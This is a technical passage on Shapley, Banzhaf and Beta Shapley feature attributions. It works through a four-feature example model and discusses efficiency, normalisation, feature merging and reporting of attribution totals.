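A model with four features has 16 coalitions. Every semivalue can be computed from the values of $v$ on those 16 coalitions, and only the weights differ. Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, so evaluating all of them soon becomes impractical. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) evaluated every coalition only for games with up to 25 players. A 25-player game has more than 33 million coalitions.

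### The weights of each rule

The table gives the weight $p_s$ of a single coalition of size $s$ when there are $n$ features. It also gives the distribution of $t$, the probability that each other feature is present. $B$ is the Beta function.

| Rule | Choice of $t$ | Weight $p_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | uniform between 0 and 1 | $\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}$ |
| Banzhaf | always 1/2 | $1/2^{n-1}$ |
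| Weighted Banzhaf | any fixed number between 0 and 1 | $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$ |
| Beta($\alpha,\beta$)-Shapley | density $t^{\beta-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}/B(\alpha,\beta)$ | $B(\beta+s,\ \alpha+n-1-s)/B(\alpha,\beta)$ |
| Leave-one-out | always 1 | 1 if $s=n-1$, otherwise 0 |

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight. Most coalitions are of middling size, so the two weightings differ greatly when there are many features. With 30 features, the Banzhaf value puts 94% of its weight on coalitions of 10 to 19 other features, and the Shapley value puts a third of its weight there. A Banzhaf attribution for a model with many features therefore mostly reflects how the model behaves on inputs with roughly half their features missing.

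For Beta Shapley, Kwon and Zou also give a form that needs no special functions. In terms of $p_s$ it is

$$p_s = \frac{\prod_{r=0}^{s-1}(\beta+r)\;\prod_{r=0}^{n-2-s}(\alpha+r)}{\prod_{r=0}^{n-2}(\alpha+\beta+r)},$$

where an empty product equals 1. For Beta(4, 1) with four features, the denominator is $5 \cdot 6 \cdot 7 = 210$. The numerators for $s = 0, 1, 2, 3$ are 120, 20, 8 and 6. Since a feature can join one, three, three and one coalitions of these sizes, the total weights per size are 120/210, 60/210, 24/210 and 6/210, or about 57%, 29%, 11% and 3%. The average marginal contributions of $a$ at the four sizes were 10, 16.67, 31.33 and 54, so its Beta(4, 1) attribution is 15.6.

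Most of the other rules are special or limiting cases of this one. Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value. If $\beta$ grows while $\alpha$ stays at 1, $t$ moves towards 1 and the attributions approach the leave-one-out values. If $\alpha$ grows instead, they approach $v(\{i\})$, the effect of adding feature $i$ to the empty set. Raising both together concentrates $t$ around 1/2, so Beta($k, k$) approaches the Banzhaf value as $k$ increases.

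### Getting the order of α and β right

Kwon and Zou's density has $\beta$ in the exponent of $t$ and $\alpha$ in the exponent of $1-t$, the reverse of the order in statistics textbooks and most software. For Beta(4, 1)-Shapley, the correct way to draw $t$ from a library's Beta distribution is therefore to pass $\beta$ first, giving parameters 1 and 4. Passing 4 and 1 produces Beta(1, 4)-Shapley, which favours large coalitions instead of small ones.

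Copying the density from a later paper can introduce other errors. *One Sample Fits All* (2024) has the exponents in Kwon and Zou's order but omits the constant $1/B(\alpha,\beta)$. For Beta(4, 1), that would make every attribution a quarter of its correct size. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) prints both exponents with their signs reversed. With $\alpha = 4$, the area under the resulting curve is infinite, so it can't be a probability density. Both formulas are correct for Beta(1, 1), so comparing the output with known Shapley values would not reveal either mistake.

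Two small tests can check an implementation. In the first, a feature that always adds 7 must receive 7. This catches a missing constant but not swapped $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because the feature gets 7 under every semivalue. The second test catches the swap with a model that outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Each feature should receive the mean of $t$, which is $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, or 1/5 for Beta(4, 1) and 4/5 for Beta(1, 4).

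### The example under five rules

The model is again $10a + 20ab + 24abc + 7d$. The quickest calculation by hand uses the share $q_k$ that each member receives of a $k$-member term. For Beta Shapley, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives it as

$$q_k = \frac{B(\alpha,\ \beta+k-1)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

Beta(4, 1) has $q_2 = 1/5$ and $q_3 = 1/15$, so $b$ receives $20/5 + 24/15 = 5.6$.

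| Rule | $q_2$ | $q_3$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2 | 1/3 | 28 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 61 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/4 | 26 | 16 | 6 | 7 | 55 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 1/5 | 1/15 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 7 | 29.8 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 4/5 | 2/3 | 42 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 97 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 54 | 44 | 24 | 7 | 129 |

The dummy axiom fixes the $d$ column at 7, so rescaling a row to make it total 61 would violate the axiom. The gap between $a$ and $b$ is 10 in every row because $b$ appears in every term that contains $a$ except $10a$. Everything else depends on how much of the interaction terms a rule distributes. Beta(4, 1) puts most of its weight on features joining small coalitions, where the other features in an interaction are usually missing, so it distributes very little of either interaction term and ranks $d$ second, ahead of $b$.

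The Shapley value ranks $c$ above $d$, 8 to 7, but the Banzhaf value ranks $d$ above $c$, 7 to 6. Feature $c$ raises the output by 24 when $a$ and $b$ are both present, and otherwise has no effect. Of the eight coalitions it can join, only $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,d\}$ contain both. Under Banzhaf, these have weights of 1/8 each, so $c$ gets a quarter of 24. Under Shapley, they have weights of 1/12 and 1/4, so $c$ gets a third. It gets more under Shapley because $\{a,b,d\}$, the coalition of all the other features, has twice the weight it has under Banzhaf.

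This kind of disagreement becomes more likely as interactions involve more features. Suppose one feature belongs to a $k$-way term worth $m$ in total, and another acts alone and adds $e$. The first feature has the higher Shapley value if $m > ke$, but the higher Banzhaf value only if $m > 2^{k-1}e$. For a three-way term, the two rankings disagree when $m$ is between 3 and 4 times $e$, as in the example, where 24 is about 3.4 times 7. For a ten-way term, they disagree when $m$ is between 10 and 512 times $e$. A model whose output depends on many features being present together could therefore have quite different Shapley and Banzhaf rankings.

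Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, distinguish the two values by how the other features' probabilities of being present are drawn. If all the features share one unknown probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is the Shapley value, as before. If each feature has its own probability, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is the Banzhaf value. A shared probability makes the features tend to appear together, so $a$ and $b$ are both present a third of the time instead of a quarter. I expect missing fields in real records to behave more like the shared case, since a half-completed form usually lacks many fields at once, but this only matters to a user who wants the coalitions to imitate real missing data.

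Beta Shapley and the weighted Banzhaf value differ in a similar way. With $t$ fixed at 0.2, the mean of $t$ under Beta(4, 1), the weighted Banzhaf values are 14.96, 4.96, 0.96 and 7. These are close to the Beta(4, 1) values because the two rules divide single effects and pair terms identically. For large terms, the rules diverge. Each member of a ten-way term receives 1/715 of it under Beta(4, 1), but less than one part in 1.9 million when $t$ is fixed at 0.2. This is because the Beta distribution occasionally produces a large $t$, and nearly all the credit for large interactions comes from those draws.

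The order of $c$ and $d$ changes when the average of $t^2$ crosses 7/24, where they tie. For a weighted Banzhaf value, the tie is at $t \approx 0.54$, just above the Banzhaf value's 1/2. Among the symmetric Beta rules, it is at Beta(2.5, 2.5). The order of $a$ and $b$ is the same for every choice of weights.

### The Banzhaf value as a measure of voting power

Lionel Penrose proposed a measure of voting power equivalent to the Banzhaf value in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in a 1965 article arguing that weighted voting does not work. For example, suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The value function is 1 for a coalition that can pass the motion and 0 for any other. The largest shareholder makes a losing coalition win in three of the four coalitions she could join. Each of the others does so in only one of four, the coalition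 containing just the largest shareholder. Their Banzhaf values are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the shareholder with 1 vote has as much power as the one with 49.

The three numbers add up to 1.25. Each is the probability that a shareholder's vote decides the result when the others each vote by tossing a coin. Guillermo Owen in 1975 and Dubey and Shapley in 1979 were among those who extended the value from votes to arbitrary games, according to *Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance* (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2014). With this extension, a model's features can be treated like voters that change the output by some amount instead of deciding it.

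### Treating two features as one

In 1988, Ehud Lehrer proposed the condition that two players' attributions must add up to what they would receive if merged into one. The Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that satisfies it. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* calls this property 2-efficiency and names it as the Banzhaf value's counterpart to efficiency.

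Merging $a$ and $b$ into a single feature $m$ turns the example into $30m + 24mc + 7d$. The coefficients 10 and 20 add up to 30, and the three-way interaction becomes a two-way interaction. The next table compares the results before and after the merge.

| Rule | $a$ and $b$, added | $m$ | $c$ before | $c$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 46 | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Banzhaf | 42 | 42 | 6 | 12 |
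| Beta(4, 1) | 21.2 | 34.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 74 | 49.2 | 16 | 19.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 98 | 54 | 24 | 24 |

Only the Banzhaf value gives the merged feature the same amount as its parts had in total. Under Shapley, merging $a$ and $b$ lowers their combined value by 4, and $c$ gains that 4 because the total must stay at 61. Leave-one-out counts the 20 and the 24 twice when $a$ and $b$ are separate, but only once when they are merged. So someone could make a fact look more important by splitting it across two interacting columns under leave-one-out or Beta(1, 4), or by combining those columns under Beta(4, 1).

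The guarantee covers only the two features that merge, however. When $a$ and $b$ merge, the Banzhaf value of $c$ doubles from 6 to 12, which moves it from behind $d$ to well ahead of it. The guarantee also doesn't extend to groups of three. The Banzhaf values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ sum to 48, but a single feature made from all three would receive 54. If $a$ is merged with $b$ and the result is then merged with $c$, each step preserves the sum of the two values being merged, but by the second step $c$ has a value of 12 instead of 6. Analysts who use Banzhaf values therefore still need to decide how to group columns before they compute anything, and to report the grouping.

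Béal and colleagues report a theorem by André Casajus that, when the set of players can vary, the Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies both the dummy axiom and 2-efficiency. Linearity, symmetry and monotonicity follow from these two axioms, so the theorem doesn't need to assume them.

Béal and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a fixed set of players, with a condition they call strong transfer invariance in place of merging. It requires that if $v$ rises by some amount for one coalition and falls by the same amount for another, the attribution of any player in both coalitions stays the same. The Banzhaf value satisfies this condition because it weights both coalitions equally. The Shapley value violates it, since raising $v(\{a,b\})$ by 3 and lowering $v(N)$ by 3 reduces the Shapley value of $a$ from 28 to 27.5.

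Feature $c$, which adds 24 to two coalitions and 0 to six, illustrates the argument for uniqueness. We lower $v$ by 18 for the two coalitions that contain $a$, $b$ and $c$, and raise it by 6 for the other six that contain $c$. These changes sum to zero and every affected coalition contains $c$, so we can make them through a series of transfers that don't change $c$'s attribution. Now $c$ adds exactly 6 to every coalition, so the dummy axiom gives it 6. The same steps work for any feature of any model and always give its average marginal contribution.

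Under this condition, a change in output counts equally whether nearly all of the input is missing or none of it is. Whether that is desirable depends on the use. An analyst who mainly trusts the model's output near complete inputs has a good reason to reject the condition.

### The best linear summary of the model

The Banzhaf value also answers a question that does not mention games at all. Suppose someone wants to approximate $v$ by a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature present, choosing these numbers to minimise the sum of squared errors over all $2^n$ coalitions. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman showed in 1992 that the best amounts are the Banzhaf values. For the example, the fit is

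$$-11 + 26a + 16b + 6c + 7d.$$

Eight of the 16 coalitions contain $c$ and eight do not. Each other feature is present in exactly half of each group, so its effect on the linear fit cancels between the groups. The slope for $c$ is therefore the difference between the group means, $19.5 - 13.5 = 6$. This difference is also the average marginal contribution of $c$, because each coalition without $c$ can be paired with the same coalition plus $c$. The constant makes the fit correct on average, so it equals the mean of $v$ minus half of the Banzhaf total, $16.5 - 27.5 = -11$.

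The fit gives 44 at the explained input, where the model gives 61. For the empty coalition it gives its constant, $-11$, where $v$ is 0. In the attribution table, the Banzhaf total of 55 is only 6 below 61 because it leaves out this constant. Using the Banzhaf values as a linear model requires adding the constant, and the result may not reproduce the prediction because it summarizes all 16 coalitions, of which the explained input is one.

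Marichal and Mathonet also measure how well the linear fit summarizes $v$ by the share of the variance it explains. This share is a quarter of the sum of the squared Banzhaf values, divided by the variance of $v$ over all coalitions. In this example it is $254.25/345.25$, or 74%. The remaining 26% comes from interactions, which a linear fit cannot express. Anyone who has already evaluated all the coalitions can compute this share with almost no extra work, and it seems well worth reporting next to the attributions.

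The slopes become the weighted Banzhaf values when each coalition is weighted by the probability that it forms if every feature is present with probability $t$. At $t = 0.8$ the coalitions close to the full set dominate, and the fitted value at the explained input rises from 44 to 57.7. As $t$ approaches 1, the slopes approach the leave-one-out values and the fitted value approaches 61. In that limit the fit is exact for the complete input and for removing any single feature, but very inaccurate for coalitions far from the full set, giving the empty coalition a value of $61 - 129 = -68$.

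The constant is easy to overlook. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, say the Banzhaf result comes from a fit without one. In the example, the best amounts without a constant are 21.6, 11.6, 1.6 and 2.6. All four are 4.4 too low, and $d$ gets 2.6 for a contribution that is always 7. The features keep their order, so a programmer who checks only the ranking would miss the error.

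The Shapley value comes from a different fit, which Abraham Charnes and colleagues described in 1988. This fit has no constant, must equal $v(N)$ at the full set, and weights each coalition of size $s$ between 1 and $n-1$ by $1/\binom{n-2}{s-1}$. With four features, coalitions of one or three features get twice the weight of coalitions of two. Faigle and Grabisch invert this weight, printing it as $\binom{n-2}{s-1}$. On the example, their version gives 27, 17, 7 and 10, which add up to 61 but are not the Shapley values. The error is again visible in the feature that always adds 7, because its value should be 7 and is not.

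The Shapley fit is exact at the baseline and at the explained input, but has larger errors in between. The Banzhaf fit has the smallest possible squared error across all coalitions, but need not be exact at either end. When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, either regression can run on a sample of them. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) estimates Banzhaf values this way.

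## Deciding whether the attributions must add up to the prediction

The Banzhaf values of the four-feature example add up to 55, but the prediction is 61. Whether the difference of 6 matters depends on how people use the values. For data valuation, *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) separates decisions that depend on the size of the values, such as payments, from decisions that depend only on a training point's rank or on whether it survives a filter. The same distinction applies to features.

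### Uses that need the total

Waterfall charts start at the reference prediction and stack the attributions end to end until they reach the model's output. Raw Banzhaf values generally don't add up to the difference between the two, as Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026). In the example, the model predicted 61, but the last bar would end at 55 under Banzhaf, 29.8 under Beta(4, 1) and 129 under leave-one-out. A reader who knows the prediction would reasonably suspect a bug.

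Statements such as "this feature accounts for 30%" have a similar problem. As fractions of 61, the leave-one-out values are 89%, 72%, 39% and 11%, which add up to 211%. The Banzhaf value of $c$ is 10% of the prediction but 11% of the sum of the Banzhaf values, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a percentage. Efficiency makes the two denominators equal, but some percentages still make little sense. For example, the model $4abc - 3a$ predicts 1, and its Shapley values are $-1.67$, $1.33$ and $1.33$. These add up to the prediction, but they imply that $a$ accounts for $-167\%$ of it.

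Attributions most obviously need to add up to the total when they determine payments from a fixed budget. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and calls efficiency "practically indispensable" for rewards there. Suppose four hospitals share 61,000 euros and their joint results follow the example. Leave-one-out payments would total 129,000 euros, while Beta(4, 1) payments would leave 31,200 euros unspent.

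*Bayesian Regression Markets* (2023) studies markets where people sell features that improve someone else's forecasts. In these markets, budget balance, the condition that payments match the money available, follows from efficiency. The paper proves that Shapley weights can't guarantee budget balance for every measure of contribution. Under one measure based on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, the intermediate terms no longer cancel when the contributions are added along an ordering, so the total can differ from the budget. The designer of such a scheme has to check that each contribution is a difference between two values of the same $v$.

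Analysts often add attributions over groups, such as all the columns that encode one category or all financial features. Under an efficient rule, the subtotals of separate groups add up to the prediction gap. Without efficiency, a subtotal can exceed the model's largest possible output. In a majority rule with 101 features, for example, the Banzhaf values of 50 features sum to about 4, although the output never exceeds 1. Even under an efficient rule, a subtotal isn't the effect of the group as a unit. Merging $a$ and $b$, for instance, changed their joint Shapley value from 46 to 42.

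Efficiency also matters when one model's output is an input to another. Suppose a second model uses the 61 as an input and attributes 100 to it. To trace the 100 back to $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, an analyst can multiply each of their attributions by 100/61. The rescaled Shapley values sum to 100, but the rescaled Banzhaf values sum to 90. If three successive models each lost a tenth in this way, about 73 would remain. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the attributions at every stage sum to the final difference if the method used for each model is efficient.

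### Uses that need only an order

The attributions don't need to add up to the prediction if they are used only for ranking, such as to keep the ten highest-ranked features or to check the hundred lowest-valued training points for wrong labels. The choice of semivalue still matters, because different semivalues can rank the same players differently, as they did with $c$ and $d$.

Fixed cutoffs are risky because the features they keep can depend on the attribution method. For the majority rule with 101 features, a cutoff of 5% of the prediction would keep every feature under Banzhaf, which gives each 8%, and none under Shapley, which gives each 1%. A filter that removes the lowest tenth doesn't have this problem. A filter that removes every training point with a negative value needs zero to be meaningful, but it doesn't need the values to add up to a particular total.

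Some people also want to interpret a single feature's value on its own. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) argues for Banzhaf values partly because they correspond to the probability that changing a feature changes the prediction. The Banzhaf value equals this probability when the output is 0 or 1 and the feature never lowers it. Otherwise, it is an average change in the output, which can still be interpreted without knowing the other features' Banzhaf values.

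### How far the total can stray

The total credit for an interaction term is the number of its members times each member's share. The table gives this total for a term worth 1.

| Features in the term | Shapley | Banzhaf | Beta(4, 1) | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 10 |

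The Banzhaf total is therefore exact when no interaction involves more than two features. This covers boosted trees that test at most two features on any path, if $v$ uses a fixed baseline or a marginal average. In general, the gap between the prediction and the Banzhaf total is

$$v(N) - \sum_i \phi_i = \sum_{T} \left(1 - \frac{|T|}{2^{|T|-1}}\right) m(T).$$

In the example only $24abc$ contributes, and a quarter of 24 is the missing 6.

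Now suppose a model outputs 1 when ten conditions all hold and 0 otherwise. Each feature changes the output only when the other nine are all present, which is true of one of their 512 possible coalitions. Each Banzhaf value is therefore 1/512, and the ten values add up to about 0.02, while the prediction is 1.

Redundant features produce the same numbers. If any one of ten features is enough to make the output 1, a feature matters only when the other nine are absent, which again happens in one coalition out of 512. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses a value function of this kind. It scores features by how many adversarial examples (altered inputs that change the model's prediction) holding them fixed rules out. The examples come in groups, and fixing any one of a group's $k$ features rules out the whole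 group. Each of these features receives $1/k$ of the group's weight under Shapley and $1/2^{k-1}$ under Banzhaf. In the paper's worked example, every group has two features, so both rules give 5/6, 1/2 and 1.

*Stochastic Amortization* (2024), which trains neural networks to predict attributions, reports that Banzhaf values have a very different scale from Shapley values, partly because of the efficiency axiom. It also notes that for photographs with large objects, a large portion of the image patches must be removed before the prediction changes much. Such redundancy is common in images. Adding a patch to a half-covered photograph should therefore rarely change the prediction much, so the patch's Banzhaf value should be small.

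Totals can also be far too large. A majority rule over 101 features outputs 1 when at least 51 are present. A feature changes the output only if exactly 50 of the other 100 are present, which happens in 8% of coalitions, so the 101 Banzhaf values add up to about 8 instead of 1. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* describes the index in terms of "swings", the cases in which one voter can change the result. The total is too large because many features can have a swing at once, and the Banzhaf value counts all of them. If every feature is present with probability 1/2, the split is 51 to 50 about 16% of the time, and any of the 51 features on the larger side could then reverse the output.

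One can also write the Banzhaf total as a weighted sum of the values of $v$:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (2|S| - n)\, v(S).$$

The sum of the Banzhaf attributions gives positive weight to $v$ on coalitions with more than half the features and negative weight on those with fewer than half. If $v$ must stay between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when $v$ is 1 where the weights are positive and 0 elsewhere, which is the majority rule. With 101 features, this maximum is about 8. The sum can also be as low as about $-8$, even when the prediction is 1.

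In the sum of the Banzhaf values, $v(N)$ has a weight of only $n/2^{n-1}$, which is about 2% with 10 features and less than one ten-millionth with 30. If the prediction for the complete input rose by 1 and the output for every other coalition stayed the same, each Shapley value in a 30-feature model would rise by 1/30, but the Banzhaf values would hardly change. I'd therefore be wary of describing Banzhaf values as a breakdown of the prediction, even when their total is close to it.

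### The argument that the order is enough

In both *Beta Shapley* and *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou defend dropping efficiency by pointing out that multiplying the Shapley values by a positive constant doesn't change their order. However, this scaling breaks the dummy axiom.

The argument shows that someone who uses only the order of the attributions doesn't need efficiency. But it concerns multiples of the Shapley value, which all give the same order, so it provides no reason to expect a better order from Beta Shapley or any other semivalue. The two papers offer some separate evidence for a better order.

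Moving from Shapley to another semivalue can change the ranking of features as well as the scale of their attributions, but with only three features, Shapley and Banzhaf values always give the same ranking. The difference between two features' values depends only on terms that contain one of them and not the other. With three features, these terms have at most two members, and both rules divide them equally among their members.

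Huang and colleagues compared the order of the top five features under the Shapley and Banzhaf versions of their score, on 50 inputs from each of ten datasets. They used a similarity measure that puts most weight on the highest ranks and, with their settings, gives two identical top-five lists a score of 0.97. The average score was at least 0.95 on nine datasets and 0.83 on the tenth, a vehicle classification dataset. The lowest score for a single input in that dataset was 0.09, which is possible only if the top two features under one version were both outside the top two under the other. The orders therefore usually agree in this setting, but a high average doesn't guarantee that they agree for a particular input.

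Ranking features by absolute value can make their order depend on the total of the attributions. *WeightedSHAP* measures quality by revealing features from the largest absolute attribution to the smallest and adding up the prediction error at each step. With two features, every semivalue gives the same difference between the attributions, $v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$. Feature 1 has the larger absolute attribution when this difference and the total have the same sign, and feature 2 does when the signs are opposite. Let $v(\{1\}) = 2$, $v(\{2\}) = -3$ and $v(N) = 1$. The Shapley values are 3 and $-2$, so feature 1 comes first. A semivalue that counts only each feature's contribution to the empty coalition gives 2 and $-3$, so feature 2 comes first. The difference is 5 in both cases, but the total is 1 for the Shapley values and $-1$ for the other semivalue.

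Kwon and Zou also say that efficiency might be neither sensible nor verifiable in practice. That seems too strong for feature attribution with a fixed baseline and a deterministic model. Evaluating the model at the input and at the baseline gives $v(N)$, which we can compare with the sum of the attributions.

### Repairing the total

If the Banzhaf values don't add up to $v(N)$, they can be corrected afterwards. Multiplying each one by $v(N)$ divided by their total gives the normalised Banzhaf value. Van der Laan and van den Brink (1998) provided axioms for this value in *Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value*. In the example, the factor is 61/55. The gap can also be divided equally, which here adds 1.5 to each feature's value. A third option is to give the missing part of each interaction term to whichever of its members comes first in a fixed list.

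| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Total | Axioms broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Banzhaf | 26 | 16 | 6 | 7 | 55 | efficiency |
| Multiplied by 61/55 | 28.84 | 17.75 | 6.65 | 7.76 | 61 | dummy, linearity |
| Plus 1.5 each | 27.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 61 | dummy |
| Missing part to first member | 32 | 16 | 6 | 7 | 61 | symmetry |
| Shapley | 28 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 61 | none |

Feature $d$ adds exactly 7 to every coalition, but rescaling raises its value to 7.76 to make up for an interaction that doesn't involve $d$. The equal correction raises it to 8.5, and also gives nonzero attributions to features the model ignores. If the dataset had a fifth, unused column, the equal correction would add $6/5 = 1.2$ to every feature, raising the unused column's attribution from 0 to 1.2, while rescaling would leave it at 0.

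Rescaling breaks linearity because different parts of a model need different factors. Suppose the example is split into $10a + 20ab + 7d$ and $24abc$. The Banzhaf values of the first part already add up to its output of 37 and need no correction. Those of the second part are 6 each and add up to 18 instead of 24, so they must be multiplied by 4/3, giving 8 each. Adding the corrected parts gives 28, 18, 8 and 7, whereas correcting the whole model at once gives the second row of the table. For a random forest, normalising each tree's attributions and then averaging them would give a different result from averaging first and then normalising.

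The corrected parts sum to the Shapley values because normalising each interaction term separately gives each of its $k$ members $1/k$ of the term, which is how the Shapley value divides it. By Shapley's uniqueness theorem, only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity for every $v$, so any other repair that achieves efficiency must violate at least one of the other three axioms.

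For some models, rescaling is impossible. The Banzhaf values of $4abc - 3a$ are $-2$, 1 and 1, which add up to 0, while the prediction is 1. No factor can turn 0 into 1. Small changes to such a model make the normalised values jump:

| Model | Prediction | Raw Banzhaf: $a$, $b$, $c$ | Normalised: $a$, $b$, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.04abc - 3a$ | 1.04 | $-1.99$, $1.01$, $1.01$ | $-69$, $35$, $35$ |
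| $4abc - 3a$ | 1 | $-2$, $1$, $1$ | undefined |
| $3.96abc - 3a$ | 0.96 | $-2.01$, $0.99$, $0.99$ | $64$, $-32$, $-32$ |

In the last row, the factor is negative, so rescaling reverses the attributions' signs and order. Rescaling preserves the order only when the total and the prediction gap have the same sign.

Even when every factor is positive, normalising can change a ranking over many predictions. Analysts often rank features for a whole dataset by averaging their absolute attributions. For example, the model could be $24abc + 7d$, with one input where only $a$, $b$ and $c$ are present and another where only $d$ is present. The raw Banzhaf values of $c$ are 6 and 0, and those of $d$ are 0 and 7, so $d$ has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. Normalising raises the 6 to 8 and leaves the 7 unchanged, so $c$ then has the higher average, 4 to 3.5, even though the order within each prediction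 is the same as before.

*Stochastic Amortization* points out that normalising sampled estimates also biases them, because the factor has to be computed from the same noisy estimates. Suppose the estimated total in the example is 50 half the time and 60 the other half, averaging the correct 55. The estimate for $d$ is always 7, since every marginal contribution is 7. After normalising, it is 8.54 or 7.12, which averages 7.83 instead of 7.76. The bias is small here, but it would grow quickly as the total approached zero.

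Jaramillo Velez and colleagues knowingly accept these drawbacks. In their setting, cryptographic protection hides each client's contribution to the shared model, so client $i$ can evaluate only the empty coalition, the full one, itself alone and everyone but itself. Their Fair-Private score averages the leave-one-out value with $v(\{i\})$ and rescales the results to $v(N)$. On the four-feature example, the averages are 32, 22, 12 and 7, which total 73. Rescaling turns them into 26.7, 18.4, 10.0 and 5.8, so this time $d$'s score falls from 7 to 5.8. If the averages sum to zero, they suggest using only one of the two components, and they consider it highly unlikely that both components sum to zero.

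They also claim that no score can be linear, efficient and computable from those coalitions. The claim needs further conditions, because splitting $v(N)$ equally among the clients meets all three requirements. If the score must also satisfy symmetry and the dummy axiom, it has to be the Shapley value, which requires coalitions of intermediate size when there are four or more clients.

### The case for keeping efficiency

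*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defends efficiency for explanations, arguing that it makes the numbers a true attribution of the model's output to the features. The paper applies this standard to scores based on how often each feature changes in counterfactuals, which are altered inputs with a different outcome. These scores could add up to more or less than 1, so the paper adds a normalisation term and compares the results to normalised Banzhaf values.

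Efficiency also has a more practical benefit. If attributions sum to $v(N)$ and $v(N)$ is positive, at least one feature must receive $v(N)/n$ or more, so an efficient rule can't make every feature look unimportant when the prediction is far from the baseline. When ten conditions must all hold for the output to be 1, each Banzhaf value is 0.002, and a reader could easily dismiss all ten features even though removing any one changes the output to 0. When any one of ten features is enough, every leave-one-out value is zero. The Shapley values are 0.1 in both cases. I think this is the best argument for efficiency when the reader of a short explanation doesn't know the model's interactions.

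Authors writing about payments mostly assume efficiency. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) calls it desirable that all the value goes to the contributors, and *Addressing Budget Allocation and Revenue Allocation in Data Market Environments* (2023) reports that existing work mainly uses the Shapley value to determine what each provider is owed. When a market needs a property the Shapley value lacks, its designers tend to give up a different axiom. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) orders contributions so that raw data comes before data derived from it, and gives each group exactly the value it adds to the groups before it. These amounts still sum to $v(N)$, but symmetry holds only within a group. This is meant to stop redundant copies from diluting the value of the original data, since the ordinary Shapley value would leave the raw-data group with only half of the surplus.

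Jaramillo Velez and colleagues would give up linearity, which they regard as a technical condition with no bearing on fairness. The split example suggests that it does affect fairness. The players could be contributors, and the two parts could be separate projects with budgets of 37 and 24. Under normalised Banzhaf, $c$ would then earn 8 if the projects were settled separately but only 6.65 if they were settled together. Contributors might well object to payments that depend on how the projects are grouped.

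The same authors do, however, consider semivalues appropriate when one organisation holds all the data and only wants to know which points help its model most. *DeRDaVa* (2023) observes that much research on data valuation leaves efficiency out. Efficiency alone doesn't show that a division is fair, since crediting features in one fixed order also satisfies it. But for a waterfall chart or a fixed budget, Shapley values are a better choice than repaired Banzhaf values, because they add up to the right total and leave $d$ at 7.

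### Reporting a total that is left free

Anyone who publishes attributions that don't satisfy efficiency should give the raw values, their total and the gap. For the example, this note would be enough: "Banzhaf values, baseline all zeros: $a$ 26, $b$ 16, $c$ 6, $d$ 7. Total 55; prediction minus baseline 61; gap 6." It requires no extra model evaluations beyond those at the input and the baseline. A reader can compute any of the normalised versions from the raw values, but can't recover the raw values from normalised ones alone.

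A bar chart with every bar starting at zero suits these numbers better than a waterfall. If a waterfall is unavoidable, the 6 should have its own bar, labeled something like "not attributed", and the four features' bars should keep their raw lengths. Percentages are best left out.

For exact Banzhaf values, a non-zero gap proves that $v$ contains interactions among three or more features, but such interactions can also cancel and leave a gap of zero, as in $24abc - 24abd$. Under leave-one-out or Beta(4, 1), interactions between pairs of features also contribute to the gap, so the note must name the rule. If the values come from sampling, part of the gap may be estimation error, so the total needs its own error range.

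## Choosing weights when the model outputs are noisy: the case for Banzhaf

Someone who needs only the order of the attributions still wants that order to stay the same despite errors in $v$. Such errors are common in data valuation because network training is random. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia proved that the Banzhaf value preserves the order of the players under these errors better than any other semivalue. Most later claims that Banzhaf values are robust to noise trace back to this result.

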